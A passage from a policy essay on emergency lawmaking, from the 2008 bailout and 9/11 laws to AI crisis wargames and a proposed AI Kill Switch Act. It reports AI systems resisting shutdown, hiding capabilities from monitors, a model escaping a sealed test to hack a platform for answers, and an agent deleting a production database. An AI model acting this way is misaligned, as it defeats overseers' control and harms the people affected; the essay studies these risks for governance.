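The House then voted the bill down, against the wishes of President Bush and the leaders of both parties. The bill was unpopular and the election was five weeks away (MPR News, *House rejects bailout plan*, 2008). More than two thirds of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted no, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008), and stocks were falling before the chair announced the result.

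The Senate's version of the 2008 bailout bill raised the limit on federal bank deposit insurance to $250,000, extended several expiring tax breaks and protected many taxpayers from a tax increase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008). The House, which had rejected the bailout on Monday, then passed this version with 58 more yes votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* attributes the reversal to the market's fall, four days of lobbying and the added "sweeteners". By then the bill had grown to 451 pages.

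Legislators did their most useful work on the 2008 bailout bill before its defeat, when they added oversight of the Treasury. After the defeat, leaders mostly changed the bill to win votes. Raising the limit on deposit insurance did address the panic, but extending a tax break for business had little to do with it. The members who switched their votes may have learned something from the market's reaction, or it may only have frightened them.

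Congress had less control over what the Treasury did with the money. It had debated a plan to buy mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the vote the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks instead. In December it lent some of the money to carmakers, after the Senate had blocked a separate rescue for them. The act defined "troubled asset" broadly enough for officials to argue that both uses were legal. By then, the oversight bodies were more useful to Congress than its earlier debate about mortgages.

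The dispute in 2020 was similar. Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell introduced a bill with about $208 billion in loans and guarantees for airlines and other struggling businesses. A revised draft on March 22 replaced this with a fund of about $500 billion that also covered states and cities. Democrats objected that the Treasury could hand out too much of the fund with too little oversight, and denied McConnell the 60 votes he needed to proceed. After five days of negotiation, they had won a special inspector general, a congressional commission, a committee of other agencies' inspectors general, and a ban on loans to companies controlled by the president or members of Congress. They also won a fourth month of extra unemployment benefits. Committees held no hearings on the bill, but the Senate voted on an amendment to limit the unemployment benefits, which failed 48–48.

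The House passed the CARES Act in March 2020 without a recorded vote. Representative Thomas Massie demanded one, but leaders brought in enough members to form a quorum and held a voice vote instead. Voters therefore can't look up how their representative voted on one of the largest spending laws in American history.

The oversight that Democrats had won proved fragile. On the day he signed the law, President Trump objected to a requirement that the special inspector general report directly to Congress when agencies withheld information. The other inspectors general had chosen an official to lead their committee, but eleven days after signing the law, Trump removed him from the post that made him eligible. Congressional leaders never appointed a chair for their own commission. Legislators wrote these checks on the executive into the law in eight days, but they needed months of further effort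 to make them work.

### What members could read in 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That was three times as long as the bank rescue took, but many House members had only hours to read the text before voting on it.

The House Judiciary Committee spent part of those weeks on a bill that it amended and approved 36–0. House leaders then replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, and the House passed the replacement the same day, October 12, by 337–79. Negotiators introduced the final version on October 23. The House passed it the next day, 357–66, under a procedure that allowed no amendments. The Senate passed it on October 25 with one vote against. Much of the act consists of instructions to replace phrases in older laws, so members would have needed those laws as well to understand it.

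The time available for debate, *D* in the timing test, therefore runs from when legislators receive the actual text to the vote, not from the attack. If an AI bill were negotiated privately for weeks and reached members the night before the vote, those weeks wouldn't count.

House members insisted on keeping one important result of the earlier debate, a sunset clause that the Senate's bill had lacked. Sixteen of the surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, which gave members who had been unable to study the act in October 2001 four years to see how officials used it. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the provisions permanent and added some safeguards.

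### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Three American laws can't show whether emergency government does lasting damage to democracy. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries.

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that autocratization, a decline in a country's democratic features, was 59% more likely under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If a democracy's risk of decline in a given year were 2%, a 59% increase would raise it to about 3.2%, so most democracies would still get through the year without such a decline.

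It is harder to establish why states of emergency and democratic decline tend to occur together. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and also make it worse. There are at least three possible explanations. Emergency powers might weaken democracy by letting a leader avoid the courts and legislature. The crisis itself might weaken it, since a war or an attempted coup can do so whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Or a leader who already wants more power might declare an emergency as a pretext. *Autocratization by Decree*, a later version of the work, stresses how useful emergencies are to such leaders, who can undermine institutions while appearing to follow the constitution.

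Individual countries fit more than one explanation. In both Turkey and Hungary, an emergency helped leaders who were already concentrating power. Lührmann and Rooney discuss Turkey, which international observers no longer consider democratic, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. The Turkish government ruled under emergency powers for two years after a failed coup in 2016, but the country's democracy had been declining before that. Hungary's rapid decline began in 2010, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, ten years before the pandemic gave its government a new reason to rule by decree.

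About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied whether these provisions help governments respond to natural disasters, which no leader can stage. They found that disasters of a given severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But these countries may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker building codes or poorer hospitals, so the powers may not have caused the additional deaths.

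The pandemic was a better natural experiment than most emergencies because it reached nearly every country within a few months. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy worldwide, checked the responses of 144 governments for violations of democratic standards, such as discriminatory measures, restrictions on the media and emergency powers with no time limit. Most democracies did fairly well in 2020, though nine committed major violations and another 23 committed moderate ones. Governments that committed more violations did not have lower death rates, which counts against the idea that they had to choose between democratic standards and saving lives.

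In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, without a recorded vote in the House of Commons. But the act expired after two years, and members had secured a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. A few days after the act passed, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Both legislatures acted quickly, so speed doesn't explain why the British Parliament kept more control. The Hungarian government had a two-thirds majority and little reason to accept a limit.

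*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism could damage a democracy: emergency powers, a larger security apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers. Agencies that grow during an emergency usually remain even if the emergency decree expires. A government AI project could similarly keep its staff, computing power and secrecy rules after the law that created it expires.

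The evidence suggests that emergencies don't usually destroy democracies, but that they are most dangerous where leaders already want to escape control and nobody can stop them. A fast AI takeoff would give such leaders a long series of opportunities to escape control.

### What carries over to an AI takeoff

The laws of 2008 and 2020 show that Congress can pass a major statute in less than two weeks and improve it in the process. This weakens the argument that legislatures are too slow for an AI takeoff. It does much less to answer the concern that AI development could be kept secret from most legislators, as the Manhattan Project was, because members could act quickly only after they knew about the emergency. The falling stock market in 2008 and the deaths in 2020 were visible to everyone, but the public gets no such signal when a training run is going wrong.

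Legislators also had familiar tools in those years. Congress had lent money to companies, insured bank deposits and paid unemployment benefits before, and existing agencies could do most of the work. Legislators have no equivalent program to expand when an AI system may be deceiving its testers. Congress could also correct much of what it did. Banks repaid most of the rescue money, and if a benefit was too small, legislators could raise it in the next bill.

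The largest difference from a fast AI takeoff is that most past emergencies were single shocks. Congress acted quickly, then had months or years to see the law's effects, hold hearings and amend it. If large AI decisions came every three weeks, a law passed in 13 days would leave eight days before the next decision. A law that took 45 days, as the PATRIOT Act did, would still be in progress when the next two decisions arrived. The PATRIOT Act's sunset clause gave Congress about four years to review it, and in that time the government would have made about seventy more decisions.

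The pandemic comes closest to a series of shocks, and Congress kept up with it at first. The president signed four relief laws between March 6 and April 24, 2020, or about one every sixteen days. Then the parties stopped agreeing, and the next large relief law came eight months later, on December 27. For seven weeks, legislators worked at something like the pace of a fast takeoff, but everyone could see the problem and the main remedy was money.

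Legislatures may also find it harder to regain influence after an AI takeoff. Congress regained much of its influence over atomic weapons after 1945 because the war had ended, the bomb was no longer secret, and officials expected to need new legislation. They had begun preparing proposals for the postwar Congress in the autumn of 1944. An AI takeoff might not have a clear end at which officials give back the powers they took, and by the time legislators tried to reclaim those powers, the people running the project might no longer need the legislature's funding or votes.

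## Would a small group of officials decide better than a legislature?

If a few officials would make better decisions than Congress during an AI takeoff, it might be worth letting them decide alone. This argument is much older than AI, and its best-known American version dates from the debate over whether to adopt the Constitution.

### The case for the executive

In March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the plan for a single president in *Federalist 70* against critics who preferred an executive council. He argued that one person can usually act more decisively, energetically, secretly and quickly than any larger group. All four qualities would help the official who has a week to decide about the training run.

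In the same essay, though, Hamilton describes a large legislature as "best adapted to deliberation and wisdom" and best able to win the people's confidence, and he considers haste in lawmaking more often harmful than useful. An order to halt a training run combines executive and legislative work. Someone has to give it by the end of the week, but it also settles how much risk the country will accept to stay ahead of a rival.

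Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer because, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 70* explains, he expected the people to watch one person "more narrowly" than they would watch a group. This reasoning counts against the committee in *AI 2027*, whose ten members could blame one another. It also counts against secrecy, since people can't scrutinize a president's decision if they don't know about it.

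The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule developed a modern version of the argument after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Posner's *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11* calls it the "deference thesis", which holds that legislatures and courts should defer to the executive's policy decisions during national security emergencies. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the two argue that the executive is on average more competent in these matters and can act faster. They accept that it will sometimes be wrong, but see little reason to think that judges or legislators who step in will make things better rather than worse.

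It can be rational for a legislature to defer to the executive. Vermeule (2008) defines a rational legislature as one that revises its estimate of a risk as the evidence warrants and gives the executive new power accordingly. By that standard, a Congress that hands over power after an attack may simply have learned that the danger is greater than it thought.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compare the responses to September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times, which they attribute to broad political processes, not to legal or constitutional constraints. The bank rescue fits their account fairly well. Legislators changed the Treasury's draft by bargaining over votes, and the Treasury then spent the money in ways Congress hadn't debated. In Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, Posner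 and Vermeule concede that parts of their later book overstated the case, but add that they never thought a president could do whatever he wanted at any time. They wanted law professors to work on strengthening the political constraints on presidents instead of the legal ones.

Political constraints work only on decisions that people know about. Technology leaders got the president to weaken his order on frontier models in 2026 because he had invited them to the signing, but voters couldn't object to the NSA's talks about cryptography while they were private. Nuclear weapons are a longer-running example. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy, executive power and stifled debate have cut the public off from nuclear decisions in every nuclear-armed state.

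The claim about competence is also weaker for AI than for war. For war, the executive has generals and intelligence agencies with decades of experience, but private companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, as Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) point out in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. Congress doesn't have those people either, so the executive may still know more, but by a smaller margin. The comparative studies of natural disasters and the pandemic found no sign that less constrained executives save more lives, although neither concerned a secret security crisis, where Posner and Vermeule's argument should be strongest.

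### Why nurses read the label twice

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) challenges the assumption that urgent decisions call for discretion. Holmes, also a law professor, was in the hospital with his daughter, who was in a coma, when two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read her name and blood type aloud from the chart, and the other read the type from the bag. Then they swapped and did it again. They used precious seconds on this because they knew how easily people make fatal mistakes under pressure.

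Holmes concludes that urgency is a reason to follow rules. Nurses have no time to think during a crisis, so they follow rules that someone thought through earlier. Rules also let a team practice together, whereas nobody can practice a leader's future improvisations. And they free people to improvise where the patient's problem is unusual, because they don't have to worry about the routine steps.

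Defenders of executive discretion answer that transfusions are all much alike, whereas a national security crisis may be unprecedented. Holmes replies that they confuse urgency with novelty. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can follow a drill. Nuclear terrorism was a new threat in 2001, but it would last for decades, so officials had plenty of time to consult people and revise their plans. Holmes thinks the benefits of secrecy and speed may outweigh the harms when officials carry out a policy, but probably not when they make one.

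The suspect AI system is both urgent and new, so his distinction doesn't settle the case. But he argues that even in a new crisis, people make familiar errors, such as fixating on one danger or refusing to admit a mistake. He recommends what he calls second-order rules, which set the procedure for a decision but not its outcome. A hospital can't list every case in which a surgeon should operate, but it can require a second opinion before any major surgery. A government that can't say in advance when to halt a training run could still require a second team of testers and an official whose job is to argue against whatever the others prefer.

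None of this shows that a legislature should write the rules. Hospital staff can develop their own protocols, and outside authorities sometimes get in the way. Holmes cites a five-step checklist that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. A federal office then prohibited it for violating rules on informed consent.

Harvard professor Elaine Scarry, author of *Thinking in an Emergency*, gives ordinary citizens a larger part. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, she says that governments often make the "spurious claim" that there is no time to deliberate, and that people, seduced by this claim, have given up responsibility for governing themselves. She believes that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible", because people can think beforehand and turn their conclusions into habits. When a stranger's heart stops, someone who has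 learned CPR can help within seconds, without debating what to do. The Christian Century's review of her work describes habit as her antidote to rule by emergency.

A one-week deadline doesn't limit the thinking people do before an emergency begins. The public could prepare for an AI emergency in advance, but not as specifically as people who learn CPR, who know what a cardiac arrest looks like. Because nobody knows what an AI emergency will look like, the public could prepare only for its more predictable parts, such as who must be told and who may refuse an order.

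### What experts cannot settle

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl considers a more ambitious version of the case for experts, which he calls guardianship. Under guardianship, a small elite governs because it is better qualified than everyone else. Its members would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it when it conflicts with their own interests.

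A weapons designer or an AI researcher may have the technical knowledge, but their training doesn't give them the moral knowledge or the will. In the earlier example, testers and intelligence officers could estimate how a halt would change each risk, but their expertise doesn't show how much worse one outcome would be than the other. Dahl's alternative to guardianship rests on political equality. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* summarizes his view that letting a supposedly qualified minority decide for everyone conflicts with that principle.

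A defender of guardianship could answer that technical and moral questions are hard to separate. A legislator who doesn't understand how an AI system might deceive its testers can't judge how much to sacrifice to prevent it. This is a fair objection to uninformed voting, but the same difficulty makes it more dangerous for experts to decide alone, because a tester who calls the evidence of deception "weak" has already judged which mistake would be worse.

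In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He therefore offers a reason why experts shouldn't decide alone, but much less evidence that legislatures would decide well.

### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of a small group deciding under a threat of catastrophe. On Tuesday, October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and about a dozen advisers debated in secret until the following Monday, when he announced a naval blockade.

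On the first day, most of the group favored bombing the missile sites, and Kennedy said that the United States would certainly destroy them. Several arguments changed their minds during the week. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. According to the New York Review of Books, the comparison moved even General Maxwell Taylor, who suggested giving the Cubans 24 hours' notice before bombing them. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, became the strongest advocate of a blockade. The Air Force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. A bombing raid also couldn't be undone, while a blockade would leave the president free to bomb later.

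The president worried about blundering into war. According to Time's *Memoirs*, he had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how European governments stumbled into the First World War, and talked about their miscalculations. His own advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. American officials learned this only decades later.

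Robert Kennedy thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. He had a personal interest in how the story was told, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his own memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The History News Network calls it extremely misleading to describe him as "a dove from the start". On the first day, he objected to bombing partly because he thought it was too weak, and he raised the possibility of an invasion. He was among the people whose views changed, which damages his reputation for consistency but supports his point about time.

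The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence for legislatures. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy credited the time the group had to work "secretly, quietly, privately", as quoted in SuperSummary's *Thirteen Days*, and he thought publicity would have shortened the debate. President Kennedy briefed congressional leaders only about two hours before he addressed the nation. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged an invasion.

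The senators may have been no more reckless than the advisers. The president later pointed out to his brother that their reaction was much like the advisers' own on the first day. The advisers had six days to reconsider, while the senators had less than two hours. Nobody can know what Congress would have recommended after a week of secret debate, or whether a week of public debate would have pushed the president into an attack.

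Secrecy also did harm later. To end the crisis, the president privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and officials concealed the promise for years. Legislators and voters therefore drew lessons from an account in which firmness alone had made the Soviet Union back down.

### Exercises that simulate an AI crisis

No AI takeoff has happened yet, so researchers have watched people play through imaginary ones. RAND, a policy research organization, runs two-hour "Day After" exercises in which players usually act as the president's senior security advisers. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. Three reports titled *Infinite Potential* each cover one scenario: an attack by rogue AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a race with China (Predd, Chessen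 and Smith, 2025), and an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a longer-running game called Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project also runs games.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, rogue AI | 4 | 50 officials, former officials and analysts | Struggled to choose a response without knowing who had attacked |
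| RAND, race with China | 6 | Advisers to a fictional president | Disagreed about how much time they had, and so about whether to follow normal procedures |
| RAND, AI-designed virus | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | Asked above all for better early warning |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | People playing governments and AI companies | Often raced one another in ways that made the situation less stable |
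| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027* | People playing governments, companies and the AI itself | Made several months of decisions in each half-hour round |

In RAND's rogue AI scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players considered the attack an act of war if China was behind it, and in that case wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to stop it from spreading. They couldn't do both, and a wrong guess might have started a war with the country whose help they needed. They learned a week later in the game that a rogue AI was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted faster ways to identify an attacker and a detailed response plan prepared in advance, much as Holmes would have advised.

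The scenario of a race with China shows more directly how a sense of urgency affects procedure. In it, China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive steps that required "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. All of the players faced the same events, but Predd and colleagues found that these recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI.

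Congress has little role in these exercises, and the published account of the rogue AI runs never mentions it. Players discussed the public in two of the four runs, mostly to prevent panic or to decide what civilians should do, and couldn't agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines. This reflects the exercise's design more than the players' beliefs, because their role was to advise a president. A European series described by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* had the same bias, because it cast senior German, Dutch and French officials as cabinet members. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI laboratories also hold war games and interprets them as preparation for a political revolt against their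 products.

When events move fast enough, neither officials nor legislators make the decisions. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, in which an enemy's AI launched repeated cyberattacks, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. The Army secretary's cyber adviser asked afterwards whether people should be less involved in wartime than in peacetime. Someone has to set the rules on that before an attack.

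Such games can prove very little. Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players in RAND's rogue AI runs, and the organizers adjusted the scenario between runs. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The lessons from Intelligence Rising come from interviews with three senior facilitators, who may remember the dramatic games best. In the AI Futures Project's game, dice help determine how AI develops, and a person plays the superintelligence. Adler played that part and admits in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise. The starting assumptions may have decided two sessions that another player describes. The humans won easily when a cautious American government organized a pause, and the AI won easily when only China was cautious.

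More importantly, none of these exercises compares a small group with a legislature. Researchers could make that comparison cheaply by giving the same crisis to several groups, some with two hours and others with two days, and including opposition legislators in half of them.

### What a slower body could add

A legislature can improve officials' decisions even if it knows less than they do. To take invented numbers, suppose officials acting alone would make a disastrous mistake 30% of the time, and consulting legislators would reduce this to 20%. Consultation would then be worthwhile if the delay did less than a tenth as much harm as the disaster. However, legislators could also talk officials out of a good decision.

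Legislators can hear from people whom officials haven't invited. In the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, for example, a short hearing might have corrected the officials' mistake about the company's access to its models. A secret project would have more such misunderstandings because fewer outsiders could correct them.

Legislators may also expose errors, though their record is mixed. According to NYU Law, Holmes believes that after September 11 the Bush administration acted on disinformation that "traditional decision-making protocols" might have corrected. But Congress debated the invasion of Iraq in October 2002 and authorized it by 296–133 in the House and 77–23 in the Senate. Many members relied on the administration's faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and few senators seem to have read the full classified report. If legislators get all their information about an AI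 system from the officials running it, they will probably repeat those officials' mistakes.

Legitimacy matters even if officials would decide well. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* defines democracy by whether voters can control political decisions, not by whether those decisions turn out well. By that definition, good judgment wouldn't make a decision by ten officials democratic. The article also argues that control of nuclear weapons can't be fully democratic within one country, because their use would affect people everywhere. The same is true of a powerful AI system. Congress would represent far more people than a committee of ten, but it wouldn't represent anyone outside the United States.

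Finally, a legislature can protect the public from officials who use AI for their own benefit. The deference thesis is most persuasive when officials want what the public wants. In 1962, a nuclear war would have killed many of Kennedy's advisers and much of the public, so the advisers had good reason to look for the safest course. An official deciding who controls a powerful AI system might gain a great deal from a choice that harms the public, and expertise would make that official better at carrying it out. Opposition legislators have a strong motive to look for such abuses because they would be among the first victims. They can do so only if the president's party can't vote away their right to information.

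## Can a legislature authorize emergency action in advance?

Congress can decide in advance what an official may do about an AI training run, even one it hasn't heard of. An official with a week to decide would then be applying a law instead of improvising. How much control this gives Congress depends on how it writes the law.

### The parts of a pre-authorization

A complete pre-authorization has six parts, and each can fail in its own way.

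| Part | What the law has to settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must happen before anyone can use the power | The emergency doesn't fit the wording, or almost anything does |
| Official | Who decides that the trigger has occurred | The official gains from declaring an emergency, or works for someone who wants to ignore one |
| Permitted actions | What the official may order | The list leaves out the step the emergency requires, or has no limit |
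| Duration | When the power and any orders end | They outlast the emergency |
| Notice | Who must learn of the action, and how soon | Legislators find out too late to object |
| Review | Who can overturn the action, and on what grounds | The reviewers are too slow, or nobody can undo the action |

A weakness in one part of an advance authorization can make another part ineffective. A strictly worded trigger does little to restrain a president who decides whether it has been met, as presidents do when they declare national emergencies. A right to sue is of little use to people who are never notified of the action they could challenge.

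A pre-authorization also permits action without requiring it, so an official who leaves a dangerous system running breaks no law. A legislature that wants a halt in every such case has to write a standing rule that requires one.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The clearest American example for AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It is not law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the new Congress took office in January.

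The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order them to use it. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

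- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

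The last category is much broader than its name suggests. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to fix a login problem. The incident affected only one company, but it might fit the definition if the system were large enough for the bill to cover it.

After an incident, the secretary could order any action "proportionate" to it, from suspending certain users to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check by audit or inspection.

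| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company asks the secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force meanwhile |
| The secretary replies | 5 days after the request, and silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
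| The court rules | None |
| The secretary reports to Congress | None |
| The order ends | None |

The company would lose a right if it missed either of its deadlines for challenging an order, but the order would stand even if the secretary missed the five-day deadline. After 60 days, the company would have no formal way to argue that the danger had passed, and Congress would never get a vote on whether to continue the order.

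The report to Congress would have to name the company, the actions ordered and the finding that justified them. Without a deadline, it could arrive after the outcome was settled. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic information from public-records laws. Secrecy would be a greater problem with partial restrictions than with a full shutdown, because people would notice if a popular product went offline, and the company would have to tell its users why, where practicable.

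A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. Other violations carry up to $2 million a day. Sixty days of defiance would cost at most $1.2 billion, which a company might pay if it expected to gain a permanent lead in that time. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would probably worry the company more than the fine would.

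### The bill in a fast takeoff

The bill would do little to help the official who has a week to decide about the training run. It requires an incident to have already occurred, but the testers have only mixed evidence that one might. If they caught the system hiding an ability from its monitors during a structured test, where they would be most likely to catch it, that wouldn't count as an incident.

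Under Lieu's bill, the emergency power depends on a past incident. A "credible risk" matters only to the rules on what technical controls companies should have. Lieu describes the power more broadly, as covering a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

The bill may not cover the two events that prompted it. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents it as an answer to both. In July, OpenAI gave a model a cybersecurity test inside a sealed environment. The model escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An official could reply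 that an escaped model is no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the company would also have a good case. In the other event, the June directive against Anthropic, the model had done what researchers asked of it, so it isn't clear that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

Coverage has three conditions. Developing the system must take more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, the company must offer the system to third parties, and it must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. These conditions suit a successful commercial product. They fit badly with the systems that would matter most in a fast takeoff:

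- A model that a company uses only for its own research isn't available to third parties.
- A new model earned nothing the year before, so it might escape coverage until officials or a court decided that revenue from the company's older models counts.
- A government AI project might have no revenue at all, and the bill exempts anyone who operates a system for non-commercial use only.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) base their main loss-of-control scenario on a model of the first kind. A company uses the model internally to speed up its research tenfold, and within days or months it surpasses the best human scientists. They conclude that the best time to intervene is before the intelligence explosion. The bill's trigger would probably not have occurred by then.

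The secretary could fix some of these gaps. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, which might bring in models used internally. But those updates couldn't remove the non-commercial exemption or change what counts as an incident. And if Congress extended the bill to a government project, the president could fire the secretary for ordering the president's own project to stop.

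Even when the bill clearly covers a system, the secretary may have little time to act. In the earlier example, the system escaped 20 days after the decision to continue. If an incident occurred on the day of that decision and the company took the full 15 days allowed to report it, the secretary would have five days to act before the escape. Wasil and colleagues would give officials earlier warning by placing auditors inside AI companies, interviewing their researchers regularly and running a hotline for employees with concerns. Under their plan, the government would halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours of the first signs of an intelligence explosion. The plan settles only these first steps in advance and leaves later ones to the president and senior advisers.

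Lieu's best argument for the bill is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In June, he writes, officials had to use a "blunt trade instrument" that left them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is a strong case for having some law, and Congress could fix most of the faults above with a few amendments. The case for the present text is weaker, because the bill would not stop officials from improvising again. The Commerce Department would keep its export controls, so an administration could choose whichever law had fewer conditions.

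Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. A voter could support that requirement and still want a say in who uses that capability.

### The 2001 authorization of military force

Congress has already tried writing a short, urgent authorization for an unfamiliar threat. On September 12, 2001, the day after the September 11 attacks, the White House gave congressional leaders a draft resolution that would have let the president use force against those responsible and also "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) explains that this would apparently have allowed the president to attack any country, group or person at his sole discretion, with no time limit.

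Key legislators objected, and the final text left out the clause about future aggression. The *Authorization for Use of Military Force*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2001, allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons he "determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. The force is meant to prevent further terrorism by the same nations, organizations or persons. The operative text takes up less than a page.

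Party leaders negotiated the resolution's wording directly with the White House, and no committee reviewed it. On the morning of September 14, the Senate passed the resolution 98–0 and agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any change in the House would have delayed it by several days. After a few hours of debate, the House rejected a motion that would have required a report from the president every 60 days, and passed the resolution 420–1.

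Legislators believed they had found the right balance. According to The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere*, Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, called the text "broad enough" for the president to respond and "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, later wrote that the White House had asked minutes before the vote to add the words "in the United States", and that he refused. This exchange does not appear in the official record of the debate.

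The limits didn't hold. Officials extended the authorization to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that doesn't appear in it, and for years they didn't publicly name those forces. The Nation, citing Savell's *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2021), reports that they had invoked it for counterterrorism operations in 22 countries by 2021. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) still cites it for operations in Iraq and Syria against the Islamic State, a group that didn't exist under that name in 2001. The National Constitution Center's *Looking back authorizing military force after the 9/11 attacks* lists detention at Guantanamo Bay and strikes in Nigeria as other uses.

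The Bush administration also cited the resolution as authority for electronic surveillance without permission from a special court that Congress had set up in 1978. Congress had written a careful procedure for surveillance, and government lawyers used a broad emergency law about something else to get around it. Officials could get around a carefully limited AI law in the same way if a vaguer one remained available.

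Just Security's *Ending the Endless War* (2014) proposed three limits that the resolution lacked: an end date with the option of renewal, a list of named enemy organizations, and a list of countries or regions. In terms of the six parts, the resolution's trigger depended on the president's judgment, its list of actions was nearly unlimited, and it had no set duration. It left in place the reporting requirements of an older war powers law, but the House had rejected a stricter reporting requirement.

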